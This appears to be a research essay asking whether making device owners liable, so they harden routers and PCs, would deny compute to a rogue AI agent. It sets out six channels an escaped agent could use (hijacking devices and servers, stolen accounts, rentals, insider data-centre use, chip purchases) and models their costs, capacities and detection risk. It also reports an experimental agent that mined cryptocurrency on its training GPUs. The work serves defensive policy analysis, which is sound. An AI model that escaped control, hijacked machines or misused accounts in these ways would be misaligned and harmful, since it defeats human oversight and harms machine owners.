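# Can hardening devices deny compute to a rogue AI agent that can get it elsewhere?

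## The proposal to harden devices, and the objection from other sources of compute

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model decides on actions and carries them out with little human direction, for example by running commands on a computer or sending messages. A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any other human. To run, an agent needs compute, meaning processing power and memory. One way to limit what a rogue agent could do is therefore to prevent it from getting compute.

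In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested making owners liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to do catastrophic harm. Owners would then have a reason to harden their machines against hijacking by patching software, changing weak default passwords, replacing old hardware and watching for intruders. An obvious objection is that an agent that can't hijack machines could get its compute elsewhere, by renting cloud computers, using stolen accounts, or staying in the large data centre where it already runs.

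### What a rogue agent would need compute for

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and it is far less expensive than training, the process that produces the weights. An agent could survive a shutdown only if a copy of its weights were stored somewhere its pursuers could not reach, with enough compute there for inference.

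To run at all, an agent needs enough memory to hold its model. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes before it processes any text, and a typical home router has less than one gigabyte. Large models therefore normally run on GPUs, fast chips that operators link together in groups. With compute beyond the minimum, the agent could run more copies of itself or run the same copies faster, and with a great deal more it could train a successor. *Root Cause*, an essay on how agents might replicate themselves, says an agent would also need storage and the money to pay for everything. It adds that, unlike a human, the agent would always know exactly when its resources were due to run out.

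Nobody has yet seen an agent go through the whole sequence. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration as an insider. Sourbut writes that break-ins and break-outs had happened by October 2026, while full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical. Even the known cases are open to dispute. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the word "rogue" who said that in one case Anthropic's agents had only done what people told them to do.

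### Six channels

A rogue agent could get compute through six channels.

- The *device channel* is the hijacking of scattered machines that belong to households and small firms, such as routers, cameras, phones and PCs. An agent might try the factory password on a million home cameras and install its own software wherever the password works.
- The *server channel* is the hijacking of servers run by organisations, including servers with GPUs, or the use of servers that someone has left open. A university laboratory might leave a GPU machine reachable from the internet with no password at all.
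- The *rental channel* is cloud GPUs that the agent, or someone acting for it, pays for. The source of the money makes no difference: an agent could extort a company with ransomware and spend the proceeds on an ordinary rental contract.
- The *account channel* is the use of cloud or AI-service accounts for which someone else bears the bill, because the agent stole the account or opened it with a false identity or a bad card. A programmer might publish a company's cloud key by mistake, and the agent could start machines with it.
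- The *facility channel* is unauthorised use, from inside, of a large data centre where the agent or an accomplice already has access. A small-scale case exists. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes ROME, an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs its developers were using to train it, until Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic.
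- The *purchase channel* is buying chips through intermediaries and running them privately. An agent with money might pay a front company to fill a rented warehouse with GPUs.

The same data centre can fall under four of these channels, depending on how the agent gets access, and in each case a different person could have stopped it. If the agent breaks in from outside, it uses the server channel, and that person is the administrator who patches the server. If it pays, it uses the rental channel, and the person is the seller who checks customers. If it has a stolen login, it uses the account channel, and the person is the account holder who guards the key. If it was already at work there, it uses the facility channel, and the person is the operator who watches what its own agents are doing.

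Industry warnings in 2026 also differed on where a rogue agent might get its compute. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of rogue agents taking over the internet, which would mean hijacking devices and servers on a huge scale. According to the software company MindStudio, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for much stronger cybersecurity at "neoclouds", firms that rent out large numbers of GPUs but generally lack the security staff and budgets of the largest cloud providers. This is also a call for hardening, but of a few companies' data centres rather than everyone's routers.

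### Buterin's proposal

The liability idea comes from Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*. The abbreviation stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. Critics from the AI safety community had told Buterin that this was fine with fifty years to prepare, but that if superintelligence was perhaps six years away, someone also had to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin responded by asking which regulation would be worth supporting in that case, given that rules tend to fit current technology too closely and governments tend to exempt their own militaries.

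Buterin starts with liability and considers who could bear it. He begins with users, because they decide how a model acts, but some have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. He then considers the companies that deploy or develop models. Finally, he looks for other parties "more guaranteed to be well-resourced", and proposes liability for the "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", for instance by hacking, in the course of "some catastrophically harmful action". He wants this to create a broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computing and biological infrastructure. The proposal is only two sentences long and doesn't specify the damages, the standard of care or what counts as taking over.

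The proposal aims to protect targets instead of hunting attackers. Buterin describes this as armouring the sheep in a later essay, in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

For anyone convinced that liability is too weak, Buterin proposes a stronger measure, a soft pause. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. Others had already suggested registering AI hardware and verifying its location, and Buterin's more advanced version uses cryptography. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Because the signatures would not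 be specific to any device, the same three would keep every machine running, and every machine would stop if one body withheld its signature. This would make it difficult for a government to exempt its own armed forces.

Buterin deliberately leaves consumer hardware out of the scheme. He does not want spy chips or kill switches in laptops, and expects the nuisance of a weekly check-in to discourage anyone from extending the rule to them. This exemption is also why the proposal aims to cut compute by 90–99% rather than entirely. Buterin argues that a reduction on this scale could decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins or loses a fast fight with the humans trying to stop it. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that he repeated the figures in December 2025, in reply to a senator who wanted a moratorium on data centres, and again distinguished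 huge data centres from small systems. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, also holds that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

Buterin concedes that liability and the pause both have holes and calls them stopgaps, because as a rule of thumb a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. If that is right, household machines that are too weak to run a capable model today will eventually be able to run one, which makes hardening them more important. But privately owned computers that an agent could buy will also become more capable, and hardening wouldn't stop an agent from buying them.

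### The objection

Suppose the liability works and the world's routers, cameras and PCs become very hard to hijack. The objection is that this still wouldn't limit rogue agents, because they could get compute elsewhere.

1. A rogue agent needs a certain amount of compute. It does not need any particular machine.
2. Channels other than hijacked devices are open to it.
3. At least one of those channels is cheaper than the device channel, or can supply more compute.
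4. Therefore hardening devices does little to reduce the compute the agent can get.

Whether a rogue agent can get compute from other sources, and whether those sources are cheaper or supply more, are empirical questions whose answers can differ between agents. An agent with stolen money and a human accomplice can rent GPUs more easily than an agent with neither. People who agree that rogue agents could earn money by crime still disagree about whether compute sellers could be made to turn them away.

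The claim that any machine will do is partly empirical. Ten thousand home PCs on domestic broadband may have as much raw processing power as a room of GPUs and still be unable to run the same model at a useful speed, because the parts of a large model have to exchange data constantly. This supports the objection, since it makes hijacked devices a poor source of compute. But a hijacked PC comes with no invoice, no customer record and no seller who can cancel the contract, so an agent in hiding might accept the worse hardware.

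The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If the cheaper channel can meet only part of the agent's demand, devices may still supply the rest. How much compute hardening then denies the agent depends on the formal conditions for substitution, which is the switch from one channel to another when the first closes or becomes more expensive.

### First replies

The objection is about devices, but Buterin's proposed liability applies to "any equipment" that an AI takes over. That includes a hacked GPU server at a university, or a neocloud's data centre if an agent breaks into it. An agent that seizes the facility where it already works is arguably covered too, because Buterin mentions hacking only as an example. The liability therefore bears on the server and facility channels as well as on household devices, and it already covers the hacked data centres that an objector might cite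 as the agent's alternative.

Liability suits cloud companies better than households. An owner who cares only about money would spend up to *p* × min(*L*, *W*) on security, where *p* is the reduction in the probability that the owner's machine will play a part in a catastrophe, *L* is the damages a court would award, and *W* is what the owner can pay. Suppose the damages exceed what either owner can pay. A household with $200,000 that could lower the probability by one in a million would have an incentive of 20 cents, while a cloud company worth $10 billion that could lower it by one in ten thousand would have an incentive of $1 million. These figures are invented, but the gap between them does not depend on the details. The weak incentive for small owners is the same difficulty that led Buterin to look beyond users for someone to hold liable. Liability alone would probably do little to secure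 home routers unless it extended beyond their owners to the firms that make or supply them.

The proposal does not cover rented or purchased compute, because an agent that pays for cloud GPUs or buys chips has not taken over anything. The account channel is a borderline case, since the agent has captured someone's login but the machines behind it still work as their owner intended. Buterin does not seem eager to close the gap. Rental markets usually keep out bad customers through know-your-customer checks, which require sellers to verify who is buying, and Buterin lists these checks, along with surveillance, among the harmful side effects that well-placed liability should avoid.

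The rule is also limited because the owner is liable only when an AI uses the equipment in a catastrophic act. If an agent runs copies of itself on a hijacked server for a year and harms nobody, the owner owes nothing. The two sentences leave open whether the owner would have to pay if those copies later caused a disaster from other machines.

One can also grant the objection about compute and reply that denying compute was not the only purpose of hardening. Buterin wants secure infrastructure because an AI could use it to do harm. An agent trying to make a pathogen can't substitute rented GPUs for laboratory equipment that synthesises DNA, so a laboratory that secures this equipment denies the agent something no cloud provider sells. The same is true of the controls of a power station. Hardening of this kind can be worthwhile even if it never denies an agent any compute. But it doesn't answer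 the objection about compute, which depends on the facts about the other channels.

### What the evidence can settle

Engineering estimates can establish whether a given set of machines can run a given model, how fast, and at what cost. They also help determine whether machines are interchangeable and which channel is larger or cheaper, but an estimate of how many GPUs are available to rent does not show that a rogue agent could rent them. Controlled tests provide some evidence of what an agent could do. They can show that an AI system is able to break into a machine, copy its own weights there and start the copy, but only under conditions the experimenter chose and usually without a defender trying to remove the copy.

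The price of a stolen cloud account or a thousand hijacked PCs on criminal markets reflects how hard they are to get, including the risk of losing them. The difficulty may differ for an AI agent, which cannot easily show a face to a bank as a human thief can. Incidents can prove that an agent has used a channel without permission, but they are a poor guide to which channel it would choose if it had to find its own compute, because agents under test generally run on hardware that somebody else pays for.

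The most direct evidence for the conclusion comes from cases in which police, companies or governments closed one channel and left others open, because these cases show how much of the lost supply offenders and buyers replaced elsewhere. These people were human, so applying the result to AI agents requires an argument about how the two differ in money, skill and patience. Rules and expert judgement are evidence about whether the other channels will stay open, including under a soft pause, which would shut down industrial hardware but leave consumer devices running.

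## Theory: when closing one channel reduces what an agent can obtain

Hardening devices can hinder a rogue agent that wants thousands of GPUs in ways that it would not hinder an agent looking for a single machine. The objection that the agent can get compute elsewhere is a version of the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Economists have modeled this idea by specifying who makes an effort, how the efforts combine and how an attacker responds, but most of their models concern an attacker who needs only one way in.

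### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of people's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount. If each farmer on a low-lying island looks after one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everybody.

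Hirshleifer concluded that self-interested people fall furthest short under the best-shot rule, because each can wait for someone else to do the work. The shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule, because a farmer who neglects the wall floods his own fields too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments.

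The farmer makes an effort because the others have made theirs and his own stretch now decides the outcome. The owner of a home router has no such reason, since an agent that can't take over that router will take over another one. The farmer's example therefore offers little encouragement for a plan that relies on millions of owners.

The economist Varian applied the same rules to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, each person *i* chooses the effort *x*ᵢ that maximises *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is the person's benefit if the system works and *c*ᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort. *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system works, and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. When *F* is the sum, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. When *F* is the minimum,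 nobody gains by making more effort than the person who makes the least, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

It follows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because each new owner may be the one who cares least about security or finds it most expensive. This happens because owners differ. If they all had the same costs and benefits, Varian's model would give the same reliability for ten owners as for ten million. Owners of internet-connected devices plainly differ a great deal.

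Varian also worked out which kind of liability would make people take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for it, however careful they were. That can work when efforts add up, but in general it fails in the weakest-link case, because someone who expects full compensation from others has no reason to make an effort, and one idle person is enough to bring the system down. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and only those who fall below it pay. Buterin's proposal doesn't specify the standard of care, and by Varian's reasoning the incentive would depend on it.

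Varian models a contest between one defender and one attacker, in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it costs the attacker less, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can. The attacker in this model has no alternative target. An agent with several channels has less at stake in each, because hijacking devices gains it only the saving over its next cheapest source. Device owners might therefore need only a modest effort to make the agent give up on devices, but for the same reason the agent would lose little by giving up.

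### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) added time and uncertainty in a model they call the iterated weakest link. A defender protects one asset against several threats and can pay for a particular defence to block each one. The defender knows what the defences cost but only roughly how hard each attack is, while the attacker knows exactly how hard each one is. In every round, the attacker picks the cheapest threat still open and attacks only if doing so is profitable.

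In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack costs $15,000 to carry out, and each further one costs $1,000 more than the last. A defender who knows these figures blocks the 11 threats that cost an attacker $25,000 or less. The other 14 remain open, but nobody uses them.

Uncertainty changes the defender's best strategy. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once blocks 12 threats and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. Under much higher uncertainty, he has so little idea where to start that he blocks none and suffers an attack in every round. If he can invest again after each attack, then under the same high uncertainty he blocks seven threats at first, adds defences as attackers reveal the weak points, and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

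In a weakest-link problem, the defender can therefore stop attacks with more than half the threats unblocked, because attackers give up once the cheapest remaining attack costs more than it brings in. But parts of the model don't carry over well to rogue agents. Böhme and Moore's defender loses 2.5% of the asset's value in an attack and can learn from it, whereas nobody would want to find the weakest channel by waiting for a catastrophe. That defender also pays for all 25 defences and can spend each dollar where it does the most good. With compute, router owners, cloud companies and chip sellers each decide for themselves, and none of them has a reason to ask whether someone else's channel is weaker.

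Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, studied this lack of coordination by simulating 50 ransomware gangs and 5,000 potential victims. Requiring every victim to spend at least 2% of its resources on security in each round led to better results than letting victims decide, even though the simulated victims always chose what was best for themselves. They take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. However, they based the victims' wealth on the world's thousand largest companies, and a household can't be expected to have a security budget.

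### An agent that needs one foothold

Suppose an agent has copied its weights out of a laboratory and needs somewhere to run a single copy. Any channel is enough, so it uses the cheapest and pays min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …), where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the prices of the channels. Security engineers often draw such choices as a tree, a method Schneier (1999) proposed in *Attack Trees* for modelling threats to computer systems. An attack costs as much as the cheapest branch if the attacker can choose between branches, or the sum of the branches if he needs all of them.

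The figures in this example are invented, and real prices and capacities may be quite different. Suppose one GPU for one hour costs the agent $0.20 through stolen or fraudulent accounts, $0.50 through hijacked servers, $1 through hijacked devices and $2.50 through rental. The device price covers however many household machines are needed to match one GPU. Suppose also that the facility and purchase channels are closed.

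In the weakest-link limit, the agent runs its single copy on a stolen account for 20 cents an hour. If owners harden their devices until hijacking them costs ten times as much, the agent still pays 20 cents. Hardening accounts raises what the agent pays, but only to 50 cents, because it then moves to servers. To make the agent pay the full rental price, defenders would have to raise the hourly cost of accounts, servers and devices above $2.50.

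The price of each channel should include the cost of being caught. If providers shut down a stolen account after ten hours on average, and each move costs the agent $20 in lost work and setting up again, getting caught adds $2 an hour and brings the price of accounts to $2.20. Servers would then be cheaper than accounts, and devices might be cheaper than servers if server administrators found intruders just as quickly. Household machines that nobody watches could therefore be the cheapest channel for an agent that wants to stay hidden. Hardening them would then raise the agent's costs, at most to the price of the next cheapest channel.

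### An agent that needs volume

An agent that wants to run thousands of copies, or to train a successor, can exhaust a channel, because stolen accounts and badly secured servers are in limited supply. It gets the most compute for its money by using up the cheapest channel, then the next cheapest, and so on until it runs out of money.

In the invented example, suppose the agent can spend $10,000 an hour. Accounts can supply 2,000 GPUs, servers 1,000, and devices the equivalent of 5,000, while rentals have no practical limit. The agent takes all the accounts for $400, all the servers for $500 and all the devices for $5,000. It spends the remaining $4,100 on 1,640 rented GPUs, which brings the total to 9,640.

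| Situation (invented figures) | Accounts | Servers | Devices | Rentals | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four channels open | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,640 | 9,640 |
| Devices closed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,640 | 6,640 |
| Rentals closed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Rentals and devices closed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| All open, but devices cost $3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,640 | 6,640 |

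If owners make their devices impossible to hijack, the agent loses 5,000 GPUs but saves the $5,000 it was spending on them. It uses that money to rent 2,000 more elsewhere, so its net loss is 3,000 GPUs. In general, closing a channel with capacity *K* and price *c* reduces the agent's compute by *K*(1 − *c*/*m*), where *m* is the price of the channel it switches to, provided that channel has enough spare capacity. The agent replaces nearly all of what it lost when the two prices are close, and very little when the closed channel was almost free.

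Closing devices has a larger effect when rentals are already closed. The agent then has 8,000 GPUs, plus $4,100 an hour that it can't spend. Closing devices as well leaves it with 3,000 GPUs, so the same hardening removes 5,000 GPUs instead of the 3,000 it removes when rentals are open. Measures against different channels can therefore reinforce each other. Buterin's soft pause, which exempts household devices, would likewise make those devices more important.

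If hijacking devices costs $3 per GPU equivalent instead of $1, an agent that can rent a GPU for $2.50 never hijacks any. It gets 6,640 GPUs whether or not owners harden their devices, so the objection holds completely, but only while rentals stay open. If rentals closed, the agent could spend its remaining $9,100 on hijacking devices equivalent to 3,033 GPUs, and hardening would deny it these.

Hardening will more often raise the price of devices than close the channel. At $1.50 the agent still takes all 5,000 devices but has less left for rentals, so its total falls from 9,640 GPUs to 8,640. At $2 it can't afford all the devices and gets 7,550. At $2.50 it has no reason to prefer devices to rentals and gets 6,640, the same as if the channel were closed. In this example, defenders would gain nothing by raising the price further.

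The effect also depends on the agent's income. An agent with less than $900 an hour spends it all on accounts and servers, so closing devices has no effect on it. At $10,000 an hour, closing devices reduces the agent's compute by 31%. At $100,000 an hour, it still loses 3,000 GPUs, but these are only about 7% of the 45,640 it would otherwise have. Hardening devices therefore removes the largest share of compute from an agent with a middling income, which can use up the cheaper channels but can't rent nearly all of its compute.

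Defenders could also reduce the agent's budget. The University of Alabama's *Look for Reduction in Terrorist Attacks, but Expect More Deadly Incidents* reports that Walter Enders, an economist who studies terrorism, distinguishes policies with an "income effect" on terrorists' overall resources from those with a substitution effect. Halving the agent's budget to $5,000 would leave it with 7,100 GPUs, more than it has after losing devices. If it lost both the devices and half its budget, it would have 4,640.

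Whether any of these reductions matters depends on how many GPUs the agent's project needs. If it needs 6,000, hardening devices raises the agent's hourly bill from $3,900 to $8,400 but doesn't stop it. If it needs 8,000, the bill rises from $5,900 to $13,400, which is more than the agent can pay. With these figures, hardening devices prevents only projects that need between 6,640 and 9,640 GPUs.

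The calculation treats GPUs from every channel as equally useful, which overstates the value of devices to the agent. If slow home connections limit devices to running small models, only the work that small models can do should count, which raises the effective price of devices.

### How many devices owners would have to secure

The weakest-link problem also arises within the device channel. Suppose that 10 million devices are vulnerable and an agent needs 50,000 of them. If owners secure nine million, the agent still has access to twenty times as many as it needs. It falls short only if owners secure more than 9.95 million, or over 99.5%. In general, the share secured must exceed 1 − *R*/*V*, where *R* is the number of devices the agent needs and *V* is the number initially vulnerable.

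An owner has little reason to help reach that share. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* considers both the weakest-link game and a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected players. A player in the second game is safe as soon as others are easier to attack. Similarly, a household that changes the password on its camera protects itself, but the agent takes over a neighbour's camera instead and has as much compute as before.

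One reply is that each device can have several defences. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers what happens if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of different attempts. If a target has *n* layers of defence, each of which fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ. Against five attempts, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep this chance to about one in a thousand. Each extra layer then lets the defender withstand more than twice as many attempts at the same risk, so relatively few extra layers can make up for millions more attempts.

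The same reasoning applies to a supply of devices. If the agent makes one attempt on each of 10 million devices, and every layer stops half of the attempts that reach it, one layer leaves the agent with 5 million devices. Seven layers leave it with about 78,000 and eight with about 39,000, which is fewer than it needs. However, this assumes that the layers fail independently, which is unlikely for household devices. Many have little protection beyond a password. Devices of the same model share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them.

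Lohn's results are less favourable to the defender when attackers learn from their failures, because a layer broken in one attempt stays broken for later ones. The defender then needs some chance of detecting the attacker and removing it. In Lohn's example, 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to break hold off 100,000 separate attackers with less than a 5% chance of a breach, if defenders detect 5% of attempts. A bank could plausibly manage this, but hardly anyone monitors a home camera for hacking attempts.

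A better reply to the 99.5% figure is that vulnerable devices become harder to find long before they run out. Suppose the 10 million vulnerable devices are scattered among a billion in all. An agent that tries devices at random needs about 100 attempts for each success. Once owners have secured 90% of the vulnerable ones, it needs about 1,000, and at 99.5% it needs about 20,000.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that the effect can be much stronger for an attacker who has to choose targets. Let *d* be the share of people who are profitable to attack, *G* the net gain from attacking one of them, and *C* the cost of a failed attack. Attacking everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If *d* is 1%, *G* must be more than 99 times *C*. Otherwise the attacker has to guess which people are good targets, and must be more selective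 as good targets become rarer.

In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and one person in ten is a good target. The attacker does best by attacking about 82% of the good targets, along with some bad ones. If only one person in a hundred is a good target, the attacker does best by attacking only about a third of the good ones. A tenfold fall in the share of good targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 24, and Herley finds that the factor can exceed 1,000. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) concludes more generally that someone who attacks the internet en masse faces the sum of everybody's defensive efforts instead of the weakest link. A criminal might occasionally get into a bank account by finding out the name of the owner's dog, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it brought in.

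How much this helps depends on how much of the agent's costs come from searching. If searching accounts for all of the invented $1 price for devices, owners need to secure only 60% of the vulnerable devices to raise the price to $2.50, at which point the agent might as well rent. If searching accounts for one cent and running the machines for the other 99, owners need to secure about 99.3%, which is almost as demanding as the original threshold.

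Herley makes an exception for attacks that cost almost nothing, such as spam, where the attacker may as well try everyone. A program that tries factory passwords on every device it can reach looks much more like spam than like research into dogs' names. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) says AI improves attackers' reconnaissance and helps them prioritize targets, which would make searching even easier. But Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) points out that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract rival attackers.

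According to Herley, criminals find it much harder to turn access to a machine into money than to get the access, which is one reason so many possible attacks never happen. A rogue agent that wants the processing power itself can skip that step, but it can't use just any machine. If one device in 10,000 is both vulnerable and powerful enough, and the agent needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, Herley's formula implies that it must find some visible sign that is 500 times as common among the suitable devices as among the rest. Hardening would therefore hinder an agent sooner if it needs a good graphics card in every PC it hijacks than if it can use any router.

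### Channels that help each other

So far each channel has been a substitute for the others. Channels can also be complements, meaning an agent uses one to get more out of another. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found strong evidence of both relationships among the methods that international terrorists used between 1968 and 1988.

Hijacked devices could help an agent open fraudulent accounts. A cloud provider can easily block a thousand sign-ups from one internet address, but sign-ups sent through a thousand hijacked home computers would each come from a different, ordinary-looking address. An attacker who controls a computer can also harvest all the passwords kept on it, as Herley notes. Some of those passwords may belong to cloud accounts.

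Suppose, in the invented example, that accounts cost $0.20 only because the agent has hijacked devices, and would cost $1 without them. Closing devices now takes away the 5,000 GPUs they supplied and also makes the agent pay $2,000 for accounts that used to cost $400. Its total falls to 6,000 GPUs instead of 6,640. The agent looking for a single foothold must now pay 50 cents for a server instead of 20 cents for an account, even though it never ran anything on a hijacked device.

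Complements also weaken the objection when devices are too expensive to use for compute, which is where it seemed strongest. If devices cost $3 for every GPU they replace, an agent that can rent GPUs would not use devices for compute, but it might still want a few thousand of them for their addresses and passwords. Hardening them would then reduce its total from 6,640 GPUs to 6,000, so the price of devices as a source of compute does not fully determine how much hardening matters.

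This benefit is limited because the agent needs few devices for this purpose. An agent that needs 5,000 home addresses instead of 50,000 machines can find them until owners have secured more than 99.95% of the 10 million, unless searching stops being worthwhile sooner. It may also be able to get suitable addresses without hijacking devices, for example by paying for them. Hardening devices raises the price of accounts only to the extent that such alternatives are more expensive than hijacking.

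### When hardening devices binds

A constraint is binding if tightening it would reduce what the agent can get. If devices serve only as a source of compute, hardening them binds only when three conditions all hold.

1. The agent wants more compute than the cheaper channels can supply, and can pay for more. For an agent that needs a single foothold, this means that devices must be the cheapest channel of all.
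2. Every other channel with room to spare is dearer than devices, or closed to the agent. The larger the difference in price, the less of its loss the agent can replace.
3. Hardening goes far enough to raise the price of devices noticeably or to bring their number below what the agent would use. Where searching is expensive this may take a moderate improvement, and where it is nearly free almost every owner has to take part.

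Hardening devices may reduce the agent's compute even if the first two conditions fail, provided that devices also help the agent use another channel. The third condition must still hold, and the agent must have no equally cheap replacement for the help that devices provide.

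## Capacity and cost estimates for each channel

A hijacked gaming PC can run a small AI model on its own, fast enough to be useful to an agent. Matching one data-centre GPU on a very large model would take hundreds of gaming PCs connected by ordinary home broadband. The value of the device channel therefore depends mostly on the size of the agent's model.

### Memory

To hold its parameters (the individual weights), a model needs memory equal to their number multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes each, but anyone can round them to one byte or half a byte (4 bits), with some loss of quality. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at two bytes, 27 GB at one byte and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a few gigabytes for the text it is working on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026)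 ran a model of this size on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, but at 4 bits it would fit on a gaming card with 24 GB.

Memory also limits speed. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the processor has to read all the weights the model uses for each new token. A good gaming card reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 74 tokens a second with a 13.5 GB model. A PC without such a card reads its main memory at perhaps 60 GB a second, so it would generate about four tokens a second.

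Some models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 15 GB of memory but reads only 1.5 GB per token, so an ordinary PC with enough memory could generate up to 40 tokens a second. Counting only PCs with large graphics cards therefore understates how many could run a small agent. Such a PC would still process input slowly, because that takes more arithmetic than generating output, and agents process a lot of input. It might need five minutes or more to process 50,000 tokens of code.

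The machine counts in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates. The 10 million figure assumes that about 1% of a billion PCs have a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, and the true share could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

| Machine | Rough number in use | Memory free for a model | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | Over 1 billion | Under 0.5 GB | Nothing useful |
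| Connected camera | Hundreds of millions | Under 0.5 GB | Nothing useful |
| Smartphone | Several billion | About 4 GB | About 7 billion parameters |
| PC without a large graphics card | About 1 billion | 8–24 GB | 15–40 billion, slowly |
| PC with a 24 GB graphics card | About 10 million | 24 GB | About 40 billion |
| Server with eight H100 GPUs | Unknown | 640 GB | About 1.1 trillion |

An agent could in principle spread the 27-billion-parameter model over 135 routers with 100 MB free on each. Every token would have to pass through all 135, which would take about four seconds at 30 milliseconds per hop, and the routers' weak processors would add much more time. Almost all the compute in the device channel therefore comes from PCs. Securing routers and cameras denies an agent almost no compute, though it may deny it the home internet addresses that make fraudulent sign-ups easier.

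### How good a model on a gaming card can be

In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. One of these models, EXAONE 4.0, has 32 billion parameters and came out in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75%.

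The real gap may be wider, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, listed no newer finding on consumer hardware. If the gap has held, a gaming card can now run a model about as good as the best models of December 2025 to June 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the frontier when models of any size are counted. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking, which an agent would need for the device and server channels, the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind in October.

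Small models have improved quickly. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters and 31% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. By May 2025, a model with 8 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the size, scored 61%. Buterin estimated that laptops would take about five years to catch up with supercomputers, but on this test a small model surpassed GPT-4 in about two.

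However, a rogue agent that runs on a trillion-parameter model can't shrink itself to fit on a hijacked gaming PC. It could install a small open-weight model there and give it orders, but that model would be less capable and might not share the agent's aims. A small model trained to imitate the agent would be a closer match, but training it would take more compute. The device channel is thus much more useful to an agent that started out small.

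### Splitting a very large model between machines

In 2024, researchers discussing whether people could shut down rogue agents estimated what it would take to run a model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each. The weights take up 10 TB, so the researchers split them across 20 servers with eight H100s each, which have 12.8 TB of GPU memory in total. Each server holds a consecutive group of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next server.

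That result is small. The researchers assumed that the model represents each token as 32,768 numbers of one byte each, or about 32 kB. An ordinary data-centre link of 1 GB a second can therefore carry about 30,000 tokens a second, which they halved to 15,000 to be realistic. They also assumed that the model uses a quarter of its weights for each token, so each server does about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.75 quadrillion a second. That is 20–25% of what eight H100s can do. The servers are idle most of the time, but the arrangement works without the very fast connections that AI companies build into their own clusters.

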